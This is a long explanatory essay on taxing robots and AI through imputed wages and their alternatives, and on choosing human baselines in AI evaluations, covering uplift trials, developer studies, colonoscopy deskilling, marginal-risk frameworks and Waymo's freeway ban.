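Automation doesn't necessarily reduce tax revenue, however. Two contributors to *The Taxation of Robots* (Durán-Cabré, Daubanes and colleagues, 2019), Julien Daubanes and Pierre-Yves Yanni, argue that robots increase production by more than they cost. They assume that workers as a group keep the same share of income, so total pay should rise, and tax revenue with it.

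When wages are taxed more heavily than capital income, the effect of automation on tax revenue depends on how income is split between workers and owners of capital. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. The government takes 30% of wages and 10% of capital income, so it collects 22. If automation raises production to 110 and the shares stay the same, the government collects 24.2. But if workers get only 50 and owners get 60, it collects 21, although the economy has grown.

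### Ten clerks and one piece of software

Suppose an insurance company replaces ten clerks, who each earned $50,000 a year, with software that costs $60,000 a year. American payroll tax is 15.3% of wages at this level of pay, half from the employer and half from the worker. To compute the tax on an imputed wage, an official would have to:

1. identify the work, in this case processing claims
2. choose a comparable human, such as a claims clerk
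3. choose a wage, such as the $50,000 that the clerks last earned
4. decide how many people the software stands for
5. apply the tax rate.

Reasonable officials could get very different results:

| Assumption | Calculation | Tax per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clerks at their last wage | 10 × $50,000 × 15.3% | $76,500 |
| Thirty clerks, because the software processes three times as many claims | 30 × $50,000 × 15.3% | $229,500 |
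| Ten clerks at a wage that has since fallen | 10 × $30,000 × 15.3% | $45,900 |

The software is the same in every row, but the highest tax is five times the lowest.

The number of people to count is hard to settle because companies don't replace workers with machines one for one, as Christie points out in a paper for the think tank Bruegel. Oberson expects a single robot to replace more than one person, according to Swissinfo's *Should robots be taxed for stealing jobs?*. If the aim is to replace lost revenue, ten clerks is the better count, provided the company would never have hired the other twenty. Thirty makes sense only if the aim is to tax the software's output.

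The law would also have to specify whether the software counts as thirty workers or as one very productive worker. In 2026, most of the payroll tax applies only to the first $184,500 that each person earns. One worker earning $1.5 million would generate about $78,000 in payroll tax, including a surcharge on high earnings, compared with $229,500 for thirty workers earning $50,000 each.

If many insurers buy similar software, clerks' wages may fall, and the tax on each system would fall with them just as more people needed help. If an insurer would otherwise have sent the work to clerks in another country, the United States has lost no payroll tax, whatever those clerks would have earned.

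Chand, Kostić and Reis think in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence and Robots* (2020) that looking for comparable salaries would fail in practice. A machine may combine parts of several jobs or share a job with a person, so someone would have to work out which tasks it performs and what each is worth. Tax authorities already do something similar in transfer pricing, where they decide what one branch of a multinational should charge another for goods or services. The results are subjective, and disputes over them are increasing.

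Even a perfect imputed wage wouldn't measure the revenue the government loses. The ten clerks cost the insurer $538,250 a year, including its half of the payroll tax. Replacing them with the software raises the insurer's profit by $478,250, and the 21% federal tax on that is about $100,000. The government loses $76,500 in payroll tax and roughly $38,000 in income tax if the clerks are single and find no other work. After the added corporate tax, its net loss is about $14,000, much less than the imputed-wage tax would raise. The loss would be larger if the insurer moved the profit abroad or if competition forced it to cut its prices.

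### Could the robot pay?

Oberson would begin by taxing the company that uses the AI. Later, the AI itself might become the taxpayer, as companies did after the law began to treat them as separate legal persons. *Taxing artificial intelligence*, a later statement of the proposal published by CDBF, a Geneva centre for banking and financial law, sets four conditions for taxing the AI itself. The AI would need to be autonomous, own separate assets, have an identity the authorities could recognise, and remain under human control.

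Chand and colleagues object that an AI has no needs or spending of its own, so the tax burden would fall on someone else, probably its owner. They also consider a company that owns a self-driving taxi treated as a separate taxpayer. The same fares could be taxable twice, once as the taxi's income and again as the company's. If the taxi spent half its time driving the company's managers around, someone would have to assign a fare to those trips.

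Treating an AI as a separate taxpayer might make sense if it could earn and keep money without an owner. As long as a company owns the AI and takes the profits, taxing the company is simpler, and the same people end up paying.

### What counts as a robot?

Definitions of a robot can be far too narrow or too broad for a tax. One international technical standard defines a robot as a mechanism that can move along at least two axes, which would exclude the insurer's software. But a law that covered every labour-saving machine would include vending machines and pocket calculators. Oberson prefers a definition based on autonomy that applies whether or not the system has a body.

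Bogenschneider (2020), in *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*, replies that tax law already makes people classify their machines. For example, the same dishwasher is a business asset in a restaurant but not in a home. The owner reports how they use it, and the tax authority can check.

This answers only part of the objection. It is fairly easy to see whether a restaurant has a dishwasher, but much harder to establish whether software replaced a clerk, helped one, or replaced an older program. A definition based on autonomy would also give the insurer a reason to keep one employee clicking "approve" on every claim.

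### Work that no human ever did

AI often does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Suppose a manufacturer uses AI to read a million customer emails a year for early signs of faults. At three minutes an email, people would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 full-time jobs. At a salary of $50,000 each, the payroll tax would be $191,250. If finding the faults early is worth only $20,000 to the manufacturer, the tax would lead it to stop using AI for this work, even though the AI had replaced no workers.

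A government could avoid this by taxing only companies that dismiss people. But a new insurer that had used software from the start would then pay nothing, while an older competitor that replaced its clerks with the same software would pay the full tax. The older company might reasonably see this as a penalty for having employed people.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis (2017) raises a related problem in a story about a farmer, Luke, who replaces his harvester driver, Ken, with a robot. Luke could pay tax on Ken's last annual income, but Ken's pay would have changed if he had kept the job, and nobody can say by how much. After robots have driven harvesters for decades, there may be no human drivers whose pay could be used instead. For a new kind of machine that only robots have operated, there was never a human wage. Varoufakis also asks why Luke should pay tax on the robot but not on the harvester,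 which replaced far more farm workers.

An official could take the last known wage and raise it in line with average pay. This estimate would become less reliable each year, since pay might have risen faster than average or collapsed if the trade had survived. A time limit is a better solution. Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, proposed in 2019 that companies pay five years of payroll taxes for each worker they replaced. For the ten clerks, that would be $382,500, and nobody would have to guess what a claims clerk might earn in 2050. The lost revenue might last longer than five years, but many of the clerks would probably have changed jobs or retired by then.

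### Is it a tax on progress?

Bill Gates called for a robot tax in 2017, and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers replied that it risked being "protectionism against progress". Gates renewed the proposal in August 2026 and extended it to AI tokens, the units of text that models process. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) reports his argument that employers pay payroll tax on workers but can usually deduct the cost of a robot straight away. Gates accepts that the tax would cause some inefficiency, but thinks a richer society could tolerate it to keep people in work.

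Bogenschneider goes further and argues that taxing robots could sometimes make the economy more efficient, because the present system may encourage companies to buy too many of them. The insurer's clerks, for example, cost $538,250 a year but receive $461,750 after payroll tax. Because of that tax, the insurer would save money by buying software for $500,000, even though the clerks would do the same work for less. An additional tax of $76,500 would correct this distortion by raising the software's cost to $576,500, so the insurer would keep the clerks.

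The Tax Foundation, an American research group, denies that the tax code favours automation. It says companies can deduct wages in full, whereas they have historically had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. This is a fair point about taxes on profit, but the payroll tax still applies only to people.

Bogenschneider also accuses economists of treating payroll taxes and capital taxes differently. They often assume that payroll taxes do little harm because workers get benefits in return, but count the harm from taxes on capital. Under those assumptions, a robot tax looks inefficient before anyone examines the evidence. This criticism is somewhat convincing. Bogenschneider's claim that capital tends to move towards high-tax countries, because deductions are worth more there, is less convincing. Skilled workers and large markets may attract investment to rich countries despite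 their high taxes.

For cheap AI, the tax would probably raise money without stopping progress or saving jobs, contrary to both sides' predictions. The software in the original example costs $60,000, or $136,500 with the tax, which is still only a quarter of what the clerks cost, so the insurer would replace them either way. The greater danger to progress is in new uses such as the manufacturer's emails, where the imputed wages could be many times the value of the work.

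### How the law imputes pay and rent

American tax law already requires estimates of what some people should have earned. Many small businesses are S corporations, whose owners pay payroll tax on their salaries but not on the profits they take out. An owner who works in the business can save tax by taking a tiny salary and more in profits. The IRS can treat some of those profits as wages if the salary is unreasonably low.

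In *Watson v. United States* (2012), an appeals court upheld such a decision against an Iowa accountant. He had paid himself $24,000 a year while taking well over $100,000 a year in profits. The government's expert used surveys of accountants' pay to estimate what his work was worth, and the court accepted a figure of $91,044.

This shows that courts can impute a wage, but the accountant's case was much easier than a machine's would be. He was one person with known qualifications and duties, and many similar accountants earned ordinary salaries. The authority was also relabelling part of the money he had received, whereas a machine receives none.

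Imputed rent is a closer precedent, and Oberson uses it to justify the robot tax. Switzerland has long taxed homeowners on the rent they would have paid to live in their own homes. A company that uses robots similarly avoids paying salaries. Officials can usually estimate a home's rent from similar rented homes nearby, but automation may leave no similar workers to compare. Homeowners also resented paying cash for a tax on income they never received, and Swiss voters decided in September 2025 to abolish the tax on imputed rent. A robot tax might cause less of this resentment, since a company that replaces its clerks saves their wages.

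### Lessons from unpaid housework

Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate the value of unpaid housework. Suppose a lawyer who earns $100 an hour spends an hour cooking dinner for the family. There are four common ways to value the work, shown here with invented prices:

| Method | What it uses | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost | What the lawyer could have earned in that hour | $100 |
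| Generalist wage | What a housekeeper would earn | $18 |
| Specialist wage | What a professional cook would earn | $25 |
| Output | The price of a similar meal, less ingredients and energy | $30 |

The output method works best for the insurer's software, since officials could count the claims it processes and look up what other companies charge to process one. But once most of those companies use AI too, that price would reflect the cost of software instead of human pay. Opportunity cost doesn't suit the software, because it can process claims without giving up another job. An hourly wage isn't much help, because an hour of computing isn't comparable to an hour of a clerk's time.

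Statisticians can also tolerate errors that a tax authority can't. A national estimate of housework is useful even if it is wrong for most households, because no household is taxed on it.

### What economic models recommend

Economists have also approached robot taxes by asking which mix of taxes would leave people best off. They often start from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. It implies that governments shouldn't tax the things businesses use in production, including robots, because it is better to let businesses produce as efficiently as possible and then reduce inequality through income taxes and benefits.

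That result assumes that governments can tax different kinds of workers at different rates. In practice, a clerk and an engineer with the same income face the same tax schedule. A robot tax is therefore useful in later models. It makes robots more expensive, which raises the wages of people in routine jobs relative to everyone else's. The government can then rely less on income taxes, which discourage work.

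Durán-Cabré and colleagues include a summary by Uwe Thuemmel of the main models up to 2019:

- Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that taxing robots can be worthwhile while people still do some routine jobs. Their simulated tax rates exceed 30% of the value of the robots. Once machines do all routine work, the best rate is zero, because the tax can no longer raise anyone's wages.
- Thuemmel finds that either a tax or a subsidy could be right in theory, depending on how robots affect wages. With American data, the best policy is a tax of about 1% of the robots' value.
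- Costinot and Werning also arrive at about 1%, using a different method.

None of these models uses an imputed wage, and the difference in tax could be large. Suppose a robot worth $200,000 does the job of one person earning $50,000. A 1% tax on the robot's value is $2,000 a year, while payroll tax on the imputed wage is $7,650. Thuemmel estimates that adding the best robot tax to the best income tax would be worth only about $20 per person per year, and considers the case for it weak. The models also leave out the difficulty of defining a robot and the chance that companies would move production abroad.

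The 1% figures are based on evidence from industrial robots, which mostly hurt people in routine factory jobs. AI that replaces programmers and lawyers might reduce the pay of people who earn more than average. Taxing that AI to protect their wages could increase inequality, so these models only weakly support a tax on AI in general.

### Other things to tax

A government that wants money from automation doesn't have to impute a wage. The main alternatives are taxes on profits, capital, computing and consumption:

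| What the government taxes | Possible design | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | A higher corporate tax rate | Nobody has to define a robot | Multinationals can shift profits abroad |
| Capital | Smaller deductions for automation equipment | It uses the existing tax system | Officials must decide which equipment replaces people |
| Computing | A charge on AI tokens | Suppliers already count tokens | It also taxes uses that replace nobody |
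| Consumption | A higher sales or value-added tax | It applies whoever or whatever did the work | Poorer households spend more of their income |

Some of these taxes have been tried on a small scale. South Korea used to let companies deduct 3% to 7% of certain automation investments from their corporate tax, and it cut the deduction rate by two percentage points starting in 2018. A 2018 California law allowed San Francisco to tax fares for driverless rides at up to 3.25%. Neither measure requires estimating what a human would have earned, but it was still hard to define which equipment qualified for the South Korean deduction.

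Bogenschneider rates eleven possible robot taxes and considers a tax on imputed salary neutral between people and machines, hard to avoid and able to raise a lot of money. Bogenschneider considers a higher corporate tax rate easier to avoid, because companies can reduce their taxable profits. But these ratings are preliminary personal judgements, and "hard to avoid" seems generous for a tax that depends on disputed estimates of wages and headcount.

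Other proposals drop the comparison between robots and workers, which avoids having to decide which machine replaced which person. Chand and colleagues prefer a tax earmarked for education and retraining, which governments would introduce only if jobs or revenues declined. Varoufakis proposes a universal basic dividend, which would pay everyone from the returns on all capital. Varoufakis (2024) argues that AI has made the idea more relevant.

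A tax on computing has become popular partly because AI companies already charge by the token. The Cato Institute (2026), a critic of such taxes, lists the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the economist Simon Johnson among those who support or would consider one. The tax is based on the price of AI rather than the wages people would have earned. A 3% tax on the insurer's $60,000 software would raise $1,800, compared with $76,500 from the tax on the imputed wage. If the software's price halved, the computing tax would also halve, but the imputed-wage tax would stay the same.

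### Bills and proposals in 2025 and 2026

The main American proposals of the past two years don't tax an imputed wage. In August 2026, three members of Congress introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would charge large AI companies the higher of a tax on the value of the tokens they sell and a tax on their AI revenue (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The money would fund new jobs in areas such as housing and child care. A company that runs an openly available model itself would pay only if it used the model to cut workforce costs.

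*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a tax with starting rates of 2% of token value and 3% of revenue when unemployment is 5% or less. The rates would rise with unemployment. The tax would therefore reflect human work through the national unemployment rate, so nobody would have to decide how many clerks a particular system replaced.

Osmonbekov also describes several senators' proposals. Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax and different tax treatment for data centres, and Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on the energy data centres use. Bernie Sanders had told the Washington Examiner that he would introduce a robot tax (*Sanders plans 'robot tax' legislation to save jobs from AI*, 2025). His later bill would instead impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans a stake in the companies through shares. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's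 chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models.

One of two New York bills that focus on employers would add a surcharge of 2% of business income for certain companies that use AI or data mining, or whose AI displaces more than a set number of employees (New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A5429A* (2025)). The number of displaced workers could determine whether a company pays, but their wages wouldn't affect the amount.

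The New York State Assembly's *Robot tax act* (2025) comes closest to Oberson's idea. A company that replaced an employee with technology would pay a surcharge equal to the state and local taxes, both the employer's and the employee's, on that person's wages in their final year of employment. The bill's definition of technology includes machinery, AI algorithms and computer applications.

Using a real person's last wage avoids most of the guesswork, since the company already has the payroll records. It also keeps the tax small. The surcharge excludes federal payroll tax and is based on one year's pay, so an insurer outside New York City might owe roughly $2,000 in state income tax for each $50,000 clerk, plus smaller items such as unemployment insurance. The bill doesn't specify whether the "final year" is the last 12 months or the last calendar year. If it's the calendar year, a company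 could reduce the tax by dismissing people in January.

Officials would still have to establish that technology replaced the employee, and a new company that had never employed clerks would owe nothing. BillTrack50's *NY A03719* (2025) lists the bill's last action as its return to the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee on 7 January 2026.

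## What happens to the baseline once people use AI?

A tax official who wants to know what a harvester driver would earn may one day find no harvester drivers left. Measures of human performance have a different problem, because people often stay in the job and start using AI. When researchers recruit people to work without AI today, they may get a programmer or doctor who uses it every day and has agreed to stop for the study.

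So an AI can be compared with:

- people as they were before AI
- people as they now work, often with AI
- people who have lost AI after coming to rely on it.

Suppose a law firm is considering software that checks contracts by itself. In a test on 100 contracts, each with one serious error, the software finds 80 of the errors.

| Human baseline | Errors found | The software finds |
|---|---|---|
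| The firm's lawyers in 2020, before they had AI | 75 | 5 more |
| The firm's lawyers today, using an AI assistant | 85 | 5 fewer |
| The same lawyers on a day when the assistant is down | 65 | 15 more |

If the firm wants to replace its lawyers' checking, the middle row is the relevant baseline, because that is the work it would be giving up. The top row shows whether clients would get a better service than they did in 2020, and the bottom row shows how well the firm could cope during an outage. A researcher who recruits today's lawyers and takes away their AI assistant will measure about 65, and could easily report that as the performance of lawyers without AI, which used to be 75.

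### What a model adds

In an uplift trial, one randomly chosen group gets an AI model and the other gets only ordinary resources, usually the internet. Kelly and colleagues note that the word "uplift" implies an improvement, but the effect can also be negative. In the British trial, people who used chatbots were worse at naming possible conditions than the control group.

AI companies are particularly interested in whether their models help people do harm. A model that explains something dangerous adds little risk if anyone could find an equally good explanation in a library. In their safety policies, companies therefore often assess marginal risk, which is the difference in risk from some baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers such policies especially valuable when a model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Williams, Dreksler and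 colleagues (2025) add in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, that marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely they are.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, allows a similar comparison. According to Williams and colleagues, developers can apparently judge security risks relative to openly available models, but it is less clear whether they can do the same for safety risks. The comparison makes sense for security because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download.

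### Two trials with different answers

The largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory found no clear benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks relevant to biosecurity. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Four of those 77 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

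This is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have greatly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

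The results look somewhat different when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. They also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

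A task can also be too easy to measure uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small study from 2025, the volunteers without AI mostly succeeded, which left little for AI to improve. If 90% of a control group succeeds, even a perfect AI can raise the success rate by only 10 percentage points.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on biology problems done at a computer. Their 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that novices with AI would match experts with AI.

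The design was also less rigorous than that of the laboratory trial. Ten participants switched between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and the other 47 worked in only one condition. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

The two trials' results are compatible because answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying it out. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. A fourfold uplift on written problems is therefore weak evidence of a fourfold uplift in the laboratory. Both trials used models that are now well over a year old, so neither gives a good estimate of how much the latest models would help.

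### When the control group has AI too

The control group used to be easier to define. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early trial with 100 participants, the baseline was a control group using the internet. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above many of their results, so people in a control group can use AI without trying to.

Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries, along with all known chatbots, on the participants' devices and on the network. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI to help them. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use the search engine's "Web" tab, which leaves out the summaries. They tracked AI use on their own platform but couldn't rule it out elsewhere.

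Contamination of this kind makes AI look less useful than it is. If a share c of the control group uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does, then

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift.

Suppose 60% of people succeed with AI and 40% without it, so the true uplift is 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, the control group's success rate will rise to 45% and the measured uplift will fall to 15 points.

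Allowing the summaries isn't always a mistake, however. A trial that blocks them estimates what AI adds to the internet as it was a few years ago, which helps in judging how much AI has changed the risk overall. But a trial that allows them is more useful to a company deciding whether to release another chatbot, because it estimates what a chatbot adds to the search engine people actually have. The problem comes when researchers intend to block the summaries but accidentally let some through.

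### Programmers who won't work without AI

Some people now refuse to join a control group. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, discovered this when it tried to update an earlier experiment on programmers. In the original, which used data from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 of their own tasks, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to make them faster.

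METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

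The reason is that the trial was missing some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. An increasing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each, with or without AI. The other four take four hours each without AI but only one with it.

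| Tasks in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 28 | 16 | 43% |
| Only the six that the developer submits | 12 | 12 | 0% |

Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the developer holds back the four tasks before METR can assign them. Unfinished work can bias the result in the same direction. Some developers in METR's trial were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without it. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the tasks they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

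Refusals also change who the reference human is. If the people who benefit most from AI decline to take part, the "programmer without AI" baseline comes from programmers who don't much mind working without it.

METR thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI, but it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The first trial probably had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic, even for the tools of early 2025.

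METR is considering several changes. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to take part. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop people from holding any back, but those tasks might not resemble their real work. METR could also have each developer use AI for every task or for none, which would reduce selection bias in the tasks but might lead more developers to refuse to take part.

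Questionnaires don't need a control group, but people are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

### Do doctors get worse after using AI?

Even people who agree to work without AI may not perform as they did before they had it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that spots growths, which they then used on some days but not others. The study compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can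 turn into cancer.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | None | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Afterwards | Off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| Afterwards | On | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

The AI looks helpful compared with the same doctors on days without it, because the detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI. But that rate was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' rate before they had AI. Chance could explain either difference, but it is less likely to explain the six-point fall in unaided detection, which has an interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

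If that fall reflects a real loss of skill, it could affect many medical trials. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the control groups in earlier trials may also have included doctors who had become used to AI. If so, some of the benefit those trials found might come from doctors doing worse than usual without AI.

But the study compared two periods without randomization, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the patients may have been different and the doctors busier. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths.

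The result also depends heavily on the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so it isn't clear that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

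A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. They counted how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
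|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after they lost access to AI than before they had it, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study's estimate was a 31% drop, which is outside that interval, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely for the Norwegian group.

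The Norwegian trial isn't an exact replication, though, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could disappear once doctors stop using AI. The less experienced doctors also had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they started using it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls the result a reassuring signal. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

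The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak. A temporary loss while doctors switch between working with and without AI is more plausible, and it matters for trials because doctors in many control groups switch this way. Researchers could check for a temporary loss by measuring the same doctors' performance before any of them start using AI.

In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a decline in unaided performance isn't necessarily harmful. Doctors who no longer have to watch every frame for growths might give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. This argument is reasonable if the AI is reliable and always available, but it is less reassuring in the Polish case because the doctors' detection rate with AI was no higher than their old rate without it.

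### Freeze the baseline or update it?

Evaluators can deal with a changing baseline by fixing it at a date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical threats. For AI research, it compares the model's effect with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024. A fixed baseline shows the total change since that date, however many models contributed to it.

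A frozen baseline has the disadvantage of becoming harder to measure over time. Researchers in 2026 cannot test people as they were in 2021, and people who are denied AI in 2026 may do worse than people did then. A frozen baseline is therefore most useful when someone measured it at the time. The Polish researchers could make their comparison only because the centres had records from before they introduced the AI. A hospital that plans to introduce an AI next year could start collecting similar records now.

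Updating the baseline regularly makes it more relevant to present choices. For someone about to buy a car, for example, a comparison with newer human-driven cars is more relevant than one with older cars. But regular updates can hide gradual change. Alaga and Chen (2025) warn in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that each new model can look safe compared with existing ones while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If every new model makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely, the attack is about 2.6 times as likely after ten models.

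Several companies already allow some comparison with their competitors. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allows it to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that weakening them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

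This makes sense if the harm has become equally easy to cause whatever OpenAI does. But a company may overestimate a competitor's model or fail to notice its safeguards. Some risks, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model can add harm even if the first is just as bad. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

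The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses an updated baseline for open models, which anyone can download. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. As closed models improve, an open model that once needed intensive testing could qualify for the lighter measures without becoming less capable. This is reasonable only if the closed models make the same harmful help available. If their safeguards block that help, the open model could still add a lot of risk.

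Companies also use different baselines, and Alaga and Chen found that their policies did not consistently specify which one they meant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, which mostly judge risk against a stable baseline. At a minimum, a developer that reports a small marginal risk should specify the baseline's date and whether it includes AI.

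Reporting several baselines is usually the best solution when researchers have the resources. For a new AI model, a developer could report both the increase in risk since 2021 and the increase over the best model already available. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work without it so that doctors keep their skills.

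More baselines also give people more chances to pick a flattering one, so researchers should name the main comparison before they see the results. A clinic deciding whether to keep its AI should mainly compare it with what the clinic's doctors could do without AI once they had time to readjust. The Polish study's figure for days without AI may be too low for that purpose, and its figure from before doctors started using AI may be too high.

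## When is "better than people on average" the wrong test?

A human baseline can be recent, accurate and drawn from the right people, and still be a poor basis for a decision. An average usually counts one kind of outcome, such as crashes, across all trips. It leaves out other kinds of harm, and it doesn't show who gets hurt or whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. In some fields nobody can calculate the AI's average, because people's decisions prevent the results it depends on from being observed.

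### Danger without a crash

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. In a separate incident, another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that a spokesperson for the department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. The ban will last until the company shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

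Waymo replied that the construction site incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company said it was working with the state to resume freeway trips there, and it restricted them in other markets to "evaluate our performance", even though its crash record was still far better than human drivers'.

The ban is consistent with Waymo's crash record. Waymo built that record largely on city streets, and a car that drives into a closed lane appears in it only if it crashes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* argues more generally that a low count of some event is evidence of safety only if someone has established how the event relates to safety.

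The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the incidents were harmless. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Even if one incident in five normally ended in a collision, eleven in a row would pass without one about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹).

Waymo responded by recalling its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. It had no final fix by the end of November, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. It issued a second recall the same day as the first because its cars didn't always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. A software update had already corrected that fault.

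As Rivers points out, most people manage both of these things fairly reliably, but a good overall crash rate can hide such a weakness.

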